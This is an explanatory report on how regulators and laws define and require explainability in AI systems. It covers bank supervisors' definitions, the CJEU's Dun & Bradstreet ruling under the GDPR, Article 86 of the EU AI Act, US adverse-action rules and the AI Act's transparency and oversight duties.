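# Global standards for robust, safe and explainable AI: what "explainable" should mean for regulators

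## What do regulators mean by robust, safe and explainable AI?

Laws, technical standards and supervisory guidance in many countries call for artificial intelligence (AI) to be robust, safe and explainable. They do so most strongly where an AI system's output affects someone's livelihood or liberty, as when a bank decides on a loan or a court weighs a sentence. Engineers worked on robustness and safety long before anyone applied the terms to AI, so regulators could borrow from their work. Explainability had less of a tradition to draw on, and official bodies still disagree on its definition.

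An AI model is a mathematical procedure for turning inputs into outputs. During training, a computer uses data to adjust the model's internal settings, called parameters, until the outputs match a large set of examples well enough. A programmer does not choose these settings. An AI system is the model together with whatever makes it usable, such as the data feeds, the software, the screen a clerk looks at, and the score below which a bank refuses an application. Much about a system (who runs it, what data go in, who reviews a refusal) is easy to explain even when the model inside it is not.

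People can understand some models by reading them. A decision tree is a chain of if-then rules that a clerk could follow by hand, and a linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. By contrast, a deep neural network sends its inputs through many layers of arithmetic in which thousands or billions of parameters interact. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, mentions GPT-3, an older language model with 175 billion parameters. Reading one parameter a second would take about 5,500 years and explain very little. Unlike a rule book, a network has no line that states who gets a loan. Each parameter contributes to a great many outputs and means nothing apart from the others.

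An AI system can be too hard to understand simply because of its size, even when people wrote every rule. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) describes the "expert systems" of earlier decades, collections of hand-written rules that grew until their users could no longer follow them.

Robustness is the ability of a system to maintain its performance when inputs or conditions change. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment, in both ordinary use and foreseeable misuse. A system can have both without being explainable. For example, a neural network that reads handwritten postcodes is robust if its error rate holds steady when the ink is smudged or the envelope is crooked. It is safe if every doubtful envelope goes to a human sorter and a misreading delays the post by a day at most. Yet nobody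 in the sorting office could explain why it read a particular 7 as a 1. Chen (2024) draws a parallel with medicine in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, the record of a discussion among officials, companies and academics in Singapore. Doctors prescribed aspirin correctly long before they understood how it worked, and patients needed to know the dose and the precautions.

An explanation can expose a weakness that ordinary testing misses. Beaudouin and colleagues cite the well-known case of an image classifier, trained to tell dogs from wolves, that may label a dog a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Test photographs from the same snowy places might never reveal the fault, but an explanation of what drove the label would.

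### Official definitions of explainability

The official definitions differ over what someone has to understand, and over who that someone is.

In 2021 five US financial regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), Federal Reserve, FDIC, CFPB and NCUA, asked the industry for comment on its use of AI. Their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* defines explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". This definition doesn't specify who must understand the AI, so a complete technical record of the computation would seem to meet it, even if nobody outside the engineering team could understand the record. The OCC, which supervises national banks, was more specific in its examiners' handbook the same year. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the handbook referred to the extent to which "bank personnel"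 reasonably understand the AI's processes and outcomes. The agencies withdrew the booklet containing this wording in April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose AI principles many governments have endorsed, starts instead with the people affected by an outcome. Under its *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, a system is explainable when these people can understand how it reached the outcome. The definition includes the purpose of letting people harmed by the outcome challenge it. The OECD doubts that source code or datasets help much, because they may be too technical to explain an outcome. People should learn the factors and logic behind an outcome only "to the extent practicable", and the OECD concedes that requiring explanations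 may reduce accuracy if designers have to cut the variables to a number that humans can understand.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defines explainability in a footnote to its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The footnote describes it as how far someone can understand a model's workings "in nontechnical terms". This applies to the model in general, not to one customer's result. The footnote does not specify who should be able to understand the model, but a board member would fit, because the PRA expects boards to understand the capabilities and limits of their bank's models and to challenge the outputs of the most important ones. The definition helps a bank rate how complex, and so how risky, a model is, but it gives no rights to anyone outside the bank.

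The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) defines a meaningful explanation rather than explainability itself. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary of its 2025 paper, a meaningful explanation provides understandable, transparent and relevant insights into how an AI system makes decisions or predictions. What counts as relevant depends on who receives the explanation, and the IAIS distinguishes between recipients, with fuller technical information for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders.

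The same AI system could meet one definition of "explainable" and fail another. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and keeps on file a log of every computational step and a letter stating that the applicant's debts were too high for their income. The log by itself satisfies the US consultation wording. The letter is the kind of explanation the OECD means, provided that it is true and the applicant can use it to challenge the decision. Neither document meets the PRA's definition, which calls for a plain account of how the model works across all applicants.

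### Explainability against interpretability

Policy papers mostly use "explainability", while academic papers mostly use "interpretability". Official bodies that try to distinguish the two terms have done so in opposite ways.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for *why* a model produced an output and "interpretability" for *how* it got there. They note in a footnote that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does the reverse. In NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risk, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. NIST's 2021 draft taxonomy of AI risk already drew a similar distinction, tying explainability to whether people can easily understand the model's operations and interpretability to whether they can use the output to make a meaningful decision.

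Because of this reversal, a provider that documents only the layers and parameters of its network has worked on explainability in NIST's vocabulary and on interpretability in the FSI paper's. A regulator that took the word from one source and the test from the other would ask for the wrong document. Other sources use the terms in still other ways. Beaudouin and colleagues treat them as synonyms because English dictionaries do. The Prudential Regulation Authority defines interpretability as how easy or difficult it is to predict what a model will do, then glosses this as the degree to which someone can understand the cause of a decision. These are different abilities, since a person may predict a colleague's behaviour very well without knowing its cause. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and found that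 they often rested on coarse notions of what an explanation is. They saw no consensus on either term among people who write AI standards.

The distinction between "how" and "why" is less clear than it looks. The FSI paper's sample questions include why a model recommended accepting a credit application and how a model determined that an insurer should not cover a property. "Because the house stands on a flood plain" would answer the second question whether it began with "how" or "why". The real difference is whether the question is about a model's output or its inner workings. It is therefore clearer to define *explainability* as the extent to which someone can account for a system's output to a given person, and *interpretability* as the extent to which a person can follow the model's inner workings. These definitions are close to the FSI's, but they specify that an explanation is given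 to a particular person.

On these definitions, an interpretable model is also explainable, at least to a reader willing to work through it, but an explainable model need not be interpretable. Where nobody can read the model, the organisation must rely on a *post hoc explanation*, an account that a separate method produces after the output. Explainability also comes in degrees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that a supervisor's verdict will quite often be "yes, to a certain extent", with the threshold depending on the context and on who is assessing.

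### To whom, and for what

Once the definition includes the recipient, a regulator has to say who the recipients are. The EU's AI Act uses the term *provider* for an organisation that develops an AI system and places it on the market, and *deployer* for one that uses the system, such as a bank or an employer. An *affected person* is someone about whom a decision is made with the system's help, and a *supervisor* is a public authority that checks whether organisations comply.

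The provider and deployer of an AI system are often different companies, and some of the provider's knowledge of the system doesn't reach the deployer. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the responding firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Such a deployer may not understand its AI well enough to give customers the explanations it owes them.

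Beaudouin and colleagues use the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow for a cyclist to show how much people's needs for explanation differ. The driver needs to know at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake, and she has no time to read anything longer. The engineer who investigates afterwards needs a record of every subsystem involved, because the driver's warning alone would not be enough to fix the fault.

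The two also need explanations of different scope. A *local explanation* accounts for one output, and a *global explanation* accounts for how the model behaves in general. The table combines this distinction with the purposes that official and academic writers mention most.

| Audience | What they must be able to do | Explanation that serves them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, usually at the provider | Find and correct faults; learn where the model will fail on new data | Technical and global, with detailed traces of individual failures |
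| Supervisor | Check compliance; judge whether the organisation controls its risks | Global, with documentation, test results and a record of who was responsible |
| Deployer's staff | Decide when to rely on an output and when to override it; pass reasons on | Short and local, with the system's known limits |
| Affected person | Judge whether the decision was wrong; contest it, or change what counted against them | Local and in plain words, with the main factors and a contact for human review |
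| Public | Know where organisations use AI, and argue about whether they should | General description of purpose, data, safeguards and results |

Even a single row can contain purposes that call for different explanations. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says a person affected by a decision can use the reasons behind it to challenge it, or to change their behaviour and do better next time. If a model marked a loan applicant down for her age, knowing this would help her challenge the decision, but she couldn't change her age to do better next time. A tip such as "reduce your debts by a tenth" may get her the loan next year but leave her unaware that she had grounds to object this year.

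Financial regulation has so far covered the upper rows of the table better than the lower ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines on model risk from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, and found that none explicitly covered a firm's responsibility to customers affected by a model's output. Many explainability rules for banks concern what the bank must be able to explain internally.

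The ICO's guidance starts with the customer and defines explanation much more broadly, distinguishing six types. A *rationale* explanation gives the reasons for a decision in accessible terms. A *responsibility* explanation identifies who developed and manages the system and whom to ask for a human review. A *data* explanation covers the information used in the decision and in training. A *fairness* explanation covers the steps taken against bias and whether the individual was treated equitably. A *safety and performance* explanation covers accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, and an *impact* explanation covers effects on the individual and on society. The ICO does not require organisations to give everyone all six; the choice depends on the decision and the audience.

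The ICO also distinguishes *process-based* from *outcome-based* explanations across these types. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation governed the system properly from design to use, while an outcome-based explanation clarifies one particular result. For fairness, a process-based explanation might describe how the developers checked that the training data represented the population, and an outcome-based one would address whether the applicant fared worse than similar people.

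An unstated advantage of the scheme is that an organisation could supply most of the explanations even if it cannot interpret its own model. It could still name a reviewer, list the data and publish error rates. Only the rationale explanation depends directly on knowing what the model did. A deployer could abuse this by answering "why was I refused?" with extensive documents on governance. The ICO rules this out in its statement of purpose, which says the organisation should both demonstrate responsible conduct and make the reasoning behind the outcome clear. A rule that required only "an explanation" would not rule out such an answer.

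### Faithfulness and comprehension

A rationale explanation has to be true, and its reader has to understand it. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. *Comprehension* is whether the recipient can correctly answer questions about the decision after reading the explanation. The NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) requires both, under the names "explanation accuracy" and "meaningful". It also requires a system to offer some evidence or reasons, and to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. This last requirement is a safety rule. For example, a bird species classifier that is shown an apple should report that it finds no bird.

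Whether an explanation is faithful is separate from whether the decision was right. A bank may give a false reason for correctly refusing a bad loan, or accurately describe the mistake that led it to refuse a good one. The second explanation is more useful to a customer who wants to complain.

Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that their two requirements can conflict. A detailed explanation may closely reflect the system's processing but be useless to most audiences, while a brief one may be easy to follow but not fully characterise the system. They compare this with a professor of neuroscience who describes a finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and friends. On this view, a simple explanation is a shortened one, and they allow flexibility in measuring its accuracy.

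The comparison is too generous to AI, because the professor knows the whole finding and chooses what to leave out. Nobody fully understands how a large neural network reaches its result. The short explanation comes from a separate method that approximates the model from outside, so what the customer is told may be wrong as well as incomplete. The IAIS, in an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote, suggests that an insurer might explain a premium by saying that driving history had a 40% impact, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Any motorist can follow that explanation, but the model may not have given the factors those weights. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) warned banks that the common techniques for producing such figures assume that the inputs are not correlated, and are likely to mislead about which inputs matter when they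 are. Location and driving history might well be correlated.

Writing a separate document for each audience eases this tension but does not remove it. A supervisor can receive a long technical file and the customer a short letter, but both describe the same decision, so somebody has to check that the letter does not contradict the file. NIST's principles do not specify how far a simple explanation may depart from the model before it counts as false.

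### Law, standard and guidance

How much each of these definitions matters to a bank or its customer depends on the kind of document it appears in. A law is binding, and an authority or a court can penalise whoever breaks it. A technical standard specifies in detail how to do or measure something and is usually written by a standards body. Organisations follow it voluntarily unless a law or a contract gives it more weight. Guidance explains how a public authority interprets the law or what it considers good practice.

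Guidance varies a good deal in strength. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US agencies, is at the weak end. It contains no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor control of model risk. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to check whether a model is sound, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents, which are the hardest to explain, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

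The UK counterpart is more demanding but still not law. The Prudential Regulation Authority "expects" the banks in its scope to assess themselves against its principles at least once a year, make a named senior manager accountable, and produce their plans for fixing shortcomings on request. In its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), the regulator added that meeting these expectations is not a condition for approval of a bank's internal models, and left its definitions of explainability and interpretability unchanged.

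None of the definitions of explainability above is in a statute. The US agencies limited theirs to one consultation. The OECD's appears in a recommendation to governments, the PRA's in a footnote to a supervisory statement, and the IAIS's in a paper advising insurance supervisors. NIST's framework is voluntary, and the FSI paper expresses only its authors' views. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her cannot enforce any of these definitions and has to turn to the statutes on data protection, credit and AI.

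## What does the law already require to be explained to people?

A refused applicant in the European Union can turn first to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has given people rights over automated decisions about them. The leading case on those rights concerns a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

An Austrian phone operator turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that specialises in them, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The customer, identified as CK, asked D&B for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the GDPR. D&B withheld some of it, saying its algorithm was a trade secret.

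*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog, describes CK's score as good, while the law firm CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) describes it as negative. If the score was good, CK had strong reason to suspect a mistake but could not find it.

CK won her case early but could not get the ruling enforced. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to provide the information, and in October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court dismissed D&B's challenge, finding that it had neither given CK meaningful information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city refused. She challenged that refusal before the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked the CJEU what D&B had to do in practice. The CJEU answered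 on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, more than five years after the ruling that CK wanted enforced.

### What the GDPR says about explanation

The GDPR places its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Under Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g), a controller that makes automated decisions must tell people, when it obtains their data, about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask for the same information later. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception applies, Article 22(3) still entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

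None of these articles contains the words "right to explanation". Recital 71 comes closest, mentioning a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals form the preamble to an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR creates a right to explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the main positions. Goodman and Flaxman (2017) held that it does. Wachter and colleagues objected that Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions, not a right to have them explained, and that a recital is not legally binding. Selbst and Powles (2017) thought the question was misframed, because the GDPR's various rights together required explanation in practice. It is hard to contest a decision without knowing what it was based on.

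Legal thinking was already moving towards a right to explanation before the judgment in CK's case. The research programme AlgoSoc points to an opinion by Advocate General Pikamäe, one of the CJEU's legal advisers, in an earlier credit scoring case. Pikamäe took "meaningful information about the logic involved" to include the method behind a score and the reasons for a particular result.

### What the Court decided

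The CJEU found that the right exists, basing it on Article 15(1)(h) rather than on the recital. It began with the article's wording, which varies between language versions of the GDPR, and concluded that it covers all relevant information about how an automated process uses personal data to reach a result. It then looked at the surrounding provisions, which require controllers to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Finally, it considered the article's purpose. People need this information to use their rights under Article 22(3), so the Court read the article as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

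The controller must describe these so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court held that handing over an algorithm or other complex formula is not an explanation, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also held that the complexity of the processing does not relieve the controller of its duty to explain, so a lender that uses a neural network must give its customers the same explanation as a lender that uses a points table.

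In explanation research, "actually applied" corresponds to faithfulness and "intelligible" to comprehension. The Court required both, much as NIST's principles do, but its ruling is legally binding. The Court did not say how anyone should test for either. A short letter about the applicant's debts is good enough only if debts really were what lowered the score, and the applicant cannot check that.

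The Court suggested that, in a case like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. The consumer law post presents it as a required part of every explanation, but in the Court's own summary it is an option that the national court may accept.

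If D&B had told CK that she would have passed after two more years at her address, the explanation would have been short and clear, and CK could have checked whether D&B had the right moving date. She still would not have known whether D&B had also used her age or her payment history. A controller that sent only the counterfactual might therefore miss the Court's main requirement, that the person understands which data the controller used and how. Sending a list of the data with the counterfactual would be safer.

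The explanation also has to help people find errors. The German lawyer Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, interprets the ruling to mean that people must be able to verify that the data are accurate and that the controller processed them lawfully. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) adds that a controller may have to disclose data it created itself, such as the credit profile. That profile could be the most useful document for a customer who was refused despite a supposedly good score.

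### Trade secrets

D&B argued that the information was secret, and the Court did not reject that defence outright. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

The right of access has to be balanced against business and trade secrets case by case. An Austrian provision had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would endanger such a secret. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, from datenschutz notizen, identifies the provision as section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of the balancing in advance.

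CK may still never see the details of D&B's method, but an official will. That could matter for faithfulness, because someone who has both the secret procedure and the letter the customer received could notice that they disagree. The judgment doesn't give the authority the task of comparing them. The authority has to decide how much to disclose, which it could do without asking whether the letter was true.

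The procedure is also untried in many respects. CMS notes that the Court left open how much a company must hand over and what safeguards will protect it. In *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, A&O Shearman expects more questions about when and how the consultation should take place, and more work for the authorities. CMS and Arthur Cox both think companies can lower the risk by giving people a simple explanation that is good enough that nobody may need to ask for the algorithm. This could lead to clearer letters, but companies could also write them mainly to discourage further questions.

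The ruling binds other national courts that face the same issue. On the day of the judgment, the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Swedish data protection authority about a bank that had cited trade secrets in refusing to disclose the logic behind a mortgage rate.

### Decisions with a human in them

The largest gap in the GDPR right comes from the word "solely" in Article 22. If a bank employee weighs a credit score together with other evidence and then decides, Article 22 may not apply, and in that case neither does the part of Article 15(1)(h) about automated decisions.

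The CJEU had already dealt with this problem in *SCHUFA Holding*, a December 2023 case about a German credit agency. As Arthur Cox explains, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. In CK's case, D&B calculated the score but the phone operator made the decision. Without the *SCHUFA* ruling, D&B could have said that it decided nothing, and the operator could have said that it knew nothing about the score.

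What counts as an automated decision is still disputed. In 2025 an Austrian court asked the CJEU whether an online shop makes one when a credit rating leads it to withhold options such as "buy now, pay later", according to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025). The GDPR may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

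### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets an affected person ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain a decision it took "on the basis of the output" of that system. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so a human can have made the final choice.

The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration, justice and access to essential services, including credit. Article 86 excludes listed systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply. The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It must have an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it is enough that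 "they consider" it to have one.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". To explain the system's role, a lender might say that it scores every application and that staff review those below 600 points. To explain the main elements of the decision, the lender might say that the applicant scored 540 and that a loan officer saw no reason to depart from the score.

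That answer shows a weakness in Article 86's wording. The loan officer refused because the score was low, so the score is arguably the main element of the decision, but the article doesn't expressly require the lender to explain why the score was low. An applicant who learns only that a computer gave her 540 has little basis for challenging the decision. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* says the explanation has to give people a foundation for exercising their rights. On that view, the lender would also have to explain what drove the score. CMS thinks the Dun & Bradstreet judgment may influence how courts read Article 86, and the Court's emphasis on purpose in that case also supports requiring the fuller explanation.

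The facts of CK would fit Article 86 awkwardly. D&B ran the scoring and the phone operator took the decision, but the article appears to be written for a single organisation, the deployer, that does both. A phone operator that only buys scores could say that it is not using the AI system. The CJEU closed a similar gap under the GDPR in *SCHUFA Holding*, but Article 86 has no equivalent wording to close this one.

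A Sofia court has already asked the CJEU what the article means. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (EUR-Lex, 2025), it asked whether a phone customer may learn how the company generated automated invoices. Billing does not obviously fit any of the uses in Annex III. The CJEU dismissed a second reference from the same court as manifestly inadmissible because it lacked sufficient information (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, EUR-Lex, 2026).

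EU Law Radar reports that another case, C-245/25, includes the question of whether a deployer satisfies Article 86 if an expert has verified the AI's result using professional skill and experience. Under the article's wording, that should not be enough, because the expert's check may show that the result was right but would not tell the affected person what role the system played or what the main elements of the decision were.

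Article 86 also applies only to the extent that no other EU law already grants the right, so a person who can use Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR must do so. Under Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can also request a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, including the logic and risks. The assessment need only *involve* such processing, so the right applies even when a loan officer takes part. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, describes the GDPR as an important guide to what this explanation must contain, because the wording is so similar, but notes that not everyone agrees. Article 86 therefore adds most outside consumer credit, for example when an employer rejects a job applicant partly because of an AI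 ranking.

### When Article 86 binds

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus had postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the duties for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems in Annex III. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so people have formally had the right to an explanation since 2 August 2026.

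A deployer has two good arguments that it doesn't yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. One concerns the term "high-risk". Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, belongs to the postponed Section 1, so the deployer could say that no system has that legal status until December 2027. An affected person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers chose to leave Article 86 alone when they rewrote the timetable. She could also cite Recital 40 of the amending regulation, which attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities, none of which a lender needs in order to tell an applicant why it refused her.

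The other argument, which is harder to answer, rests on the amended Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules take effect, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a bank that installed a scoring system in 2025 and never significantly changed its design would owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but private companies have none.

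A person refused today would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. Its right to an explanation will probably matter most for systems that companies introduce or redesign after December 2027.

### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for adverse credit decisions since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant to a statement of specific reasons after an *adverse action*, such as a refusal of credit or an unfavourable change to an existing account. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally requires the lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either contain the reasons or state that the applicant can request them. These requirements apply whether a person, a points table or an AI model made the decision.

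Regulation B requires a lender to give the "principal reasons" for turning down an applicant. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Under the commentary, the lender must disclose a factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

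The American rule requires less than the CJEU does in one respect. An American lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", whereas a European controller has to explain how it used the data. The American rule is stronger in another respect, because the lender must tell a refused applicant about her right to an explanation.

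The commentary also accepts two methods of choosing the "principal reasons", so the phrase is open to interpretation even for a simple scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In the invented example below, an applicant received 20 points for income and 15 for length of employment.

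| | Income | Length of employment | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 15 | |
| Average of those who just passed | 30 | 20 | Income (10 against 5) |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 30 | Employment (15 against 12) |

The lender's main reason is her income under one method and her time in the job under the other. Both correctly describe the same points table. The reason depends on which comparison the lender makes, and the lender does not have to state that comparison in the applicant's notice.

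The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03 it took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. Circular 2023-03 says that a lender using Regulation B's sample forms, which offer a checklist of common reasons, cannot tick the nearest box if the real reason is something else. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the notice should give details such as the type of business.

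The circulars are guidance, so the bureau can withdraw them without Congress changing the law. Lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act, the regulation and the commentary. Withdrawal would remove the bureau's explicit statement that a model's complexity makes no difference to the duty, but Regulation B contains no exception for complex models.

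### Duties elsewhere

Five other countries differ widely in what triggers an explanation and what it must contain. Canada's rule binds only the federal government, and Brazil's is a bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies.

| Instrument | What triggers the duty | What the organisation must provide |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Supplying or using "high-impact" AI, for example in loan screening or hiring | A plan, which it must carry out, for explaining the result, the main criteria and an outline of the training data, as far as technically feasible |
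| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24, in force since November 2021 | An automated decision with a major impact on a person's rights and interests | An explanation on request; the person may also refuse a decision made by automated means alone |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019 | A federal department's use of an automated system to make or support an administrative decision about someone | A meaningful explanation in plain language of how and why the department reached the decision |
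| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023, Senate text | A decision, recommendation or prediction by a high-risk system that affects someone | An explanation on request, together with rights to contest the result and obtain human review |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, automated decision rules in force since February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and a chance to comment, contest it and obtain human intervention |

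South Korean and EU law differ on whether a model's complexity limits the duty to explain it. The Korean duty applies only as far as an explanation is technically feasible, so a company whose model nobody can interpret may have to explain less. The CJEU held that complexity does not excuse a controller from the duty to explain. The Korean clause better reflects what engineers can do, but it gives companies a reason to prefer opaque models, or at least no reason to avoid them.

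The Chinese provision, Article 24, does not define what an explanation must contain. By itself, it does not settle whether a company should give its general rules or the reasons for a particular result. The Canadian directive is much more specific. Explanations under it should cover such things as the role of the system, the data and criteria it used, and the principal factors behind the decision. The duty also grows with the expected impact of the system, and at the higher levels the department must send the explanation with a refusal, without waiting for a request. The directive applies to government departments, so it does not cover a bank's decision to turn down a customer.

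Brazilians already have a narrower right under Article 20 of the country's general data protection law. They can request a review of a decision based solely on automated processing, and clear information about the criteria and procedures. If the company withholds that information to protect commercial secrets, as the law allows, the data protection authority may audit the processing for discrimination. The audit examines the system itself, unlike the procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, and could uncover an unlawful criterion that a carefully written letter left out.

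The UK's new law replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which restricted automated decisions, and relies more on safeguards after the decision. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide these safeguards, though the limits are tighter where the data are especially sensitive, such as health records. The safeguards include "information" about the decision rather than an explanation of it. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account when deciding how much information is enough, but they don't have to follow it because the UK has left the EU.

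## What do technical standards add, and who writes them?

A loan officer who has to explain a refusal under Article 86 can pass on only what she knows about the scoring system, and most of that comes from the company that built it. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act set out what the provider of a high-risk system must do for deployers like her bank. Both articles are broad, so the EU relies on technical standards to turn them into requirements that an inspector could check.

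### What Articles 13 and 14 require

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. Two items in the instructions directly concern explanation, and both are required only "where applicable". The first is a description of the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and the second is information that helps deployers interpret that output.

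A provider whose credit model produces only a score could use those two words to argue that the system has no explanatory ability to describe. The general duty to make the output interpretable would still apply, but Article 13 doesn't specify whether that means understanding what the output predicts or why the system produced it. A manual might tell the loan officer that a score of 540 means a one-in-eight chance of default. She would then know what the score predicts, but not why this applicant got 540.

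Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The provider can build some oversight measures into the product, such as a stop button, but can only recommend others, such as staff training, for the deployer to carry out.

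Both articles are written for the deployer and its staff. A refused applicant benefits indirectly, if the information the provider gave the bank is good enough to pass on.

### From a legal duty to a clause someone can check

Since 1985, the EU has limited product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. For the AI Act, this process begins with a formal request from the European Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The request covers ten subjects, including transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging (the automatic recording of what a system does). Explainability is not one of the ten, so any requirements on it will have to come under transparency or human oversight.

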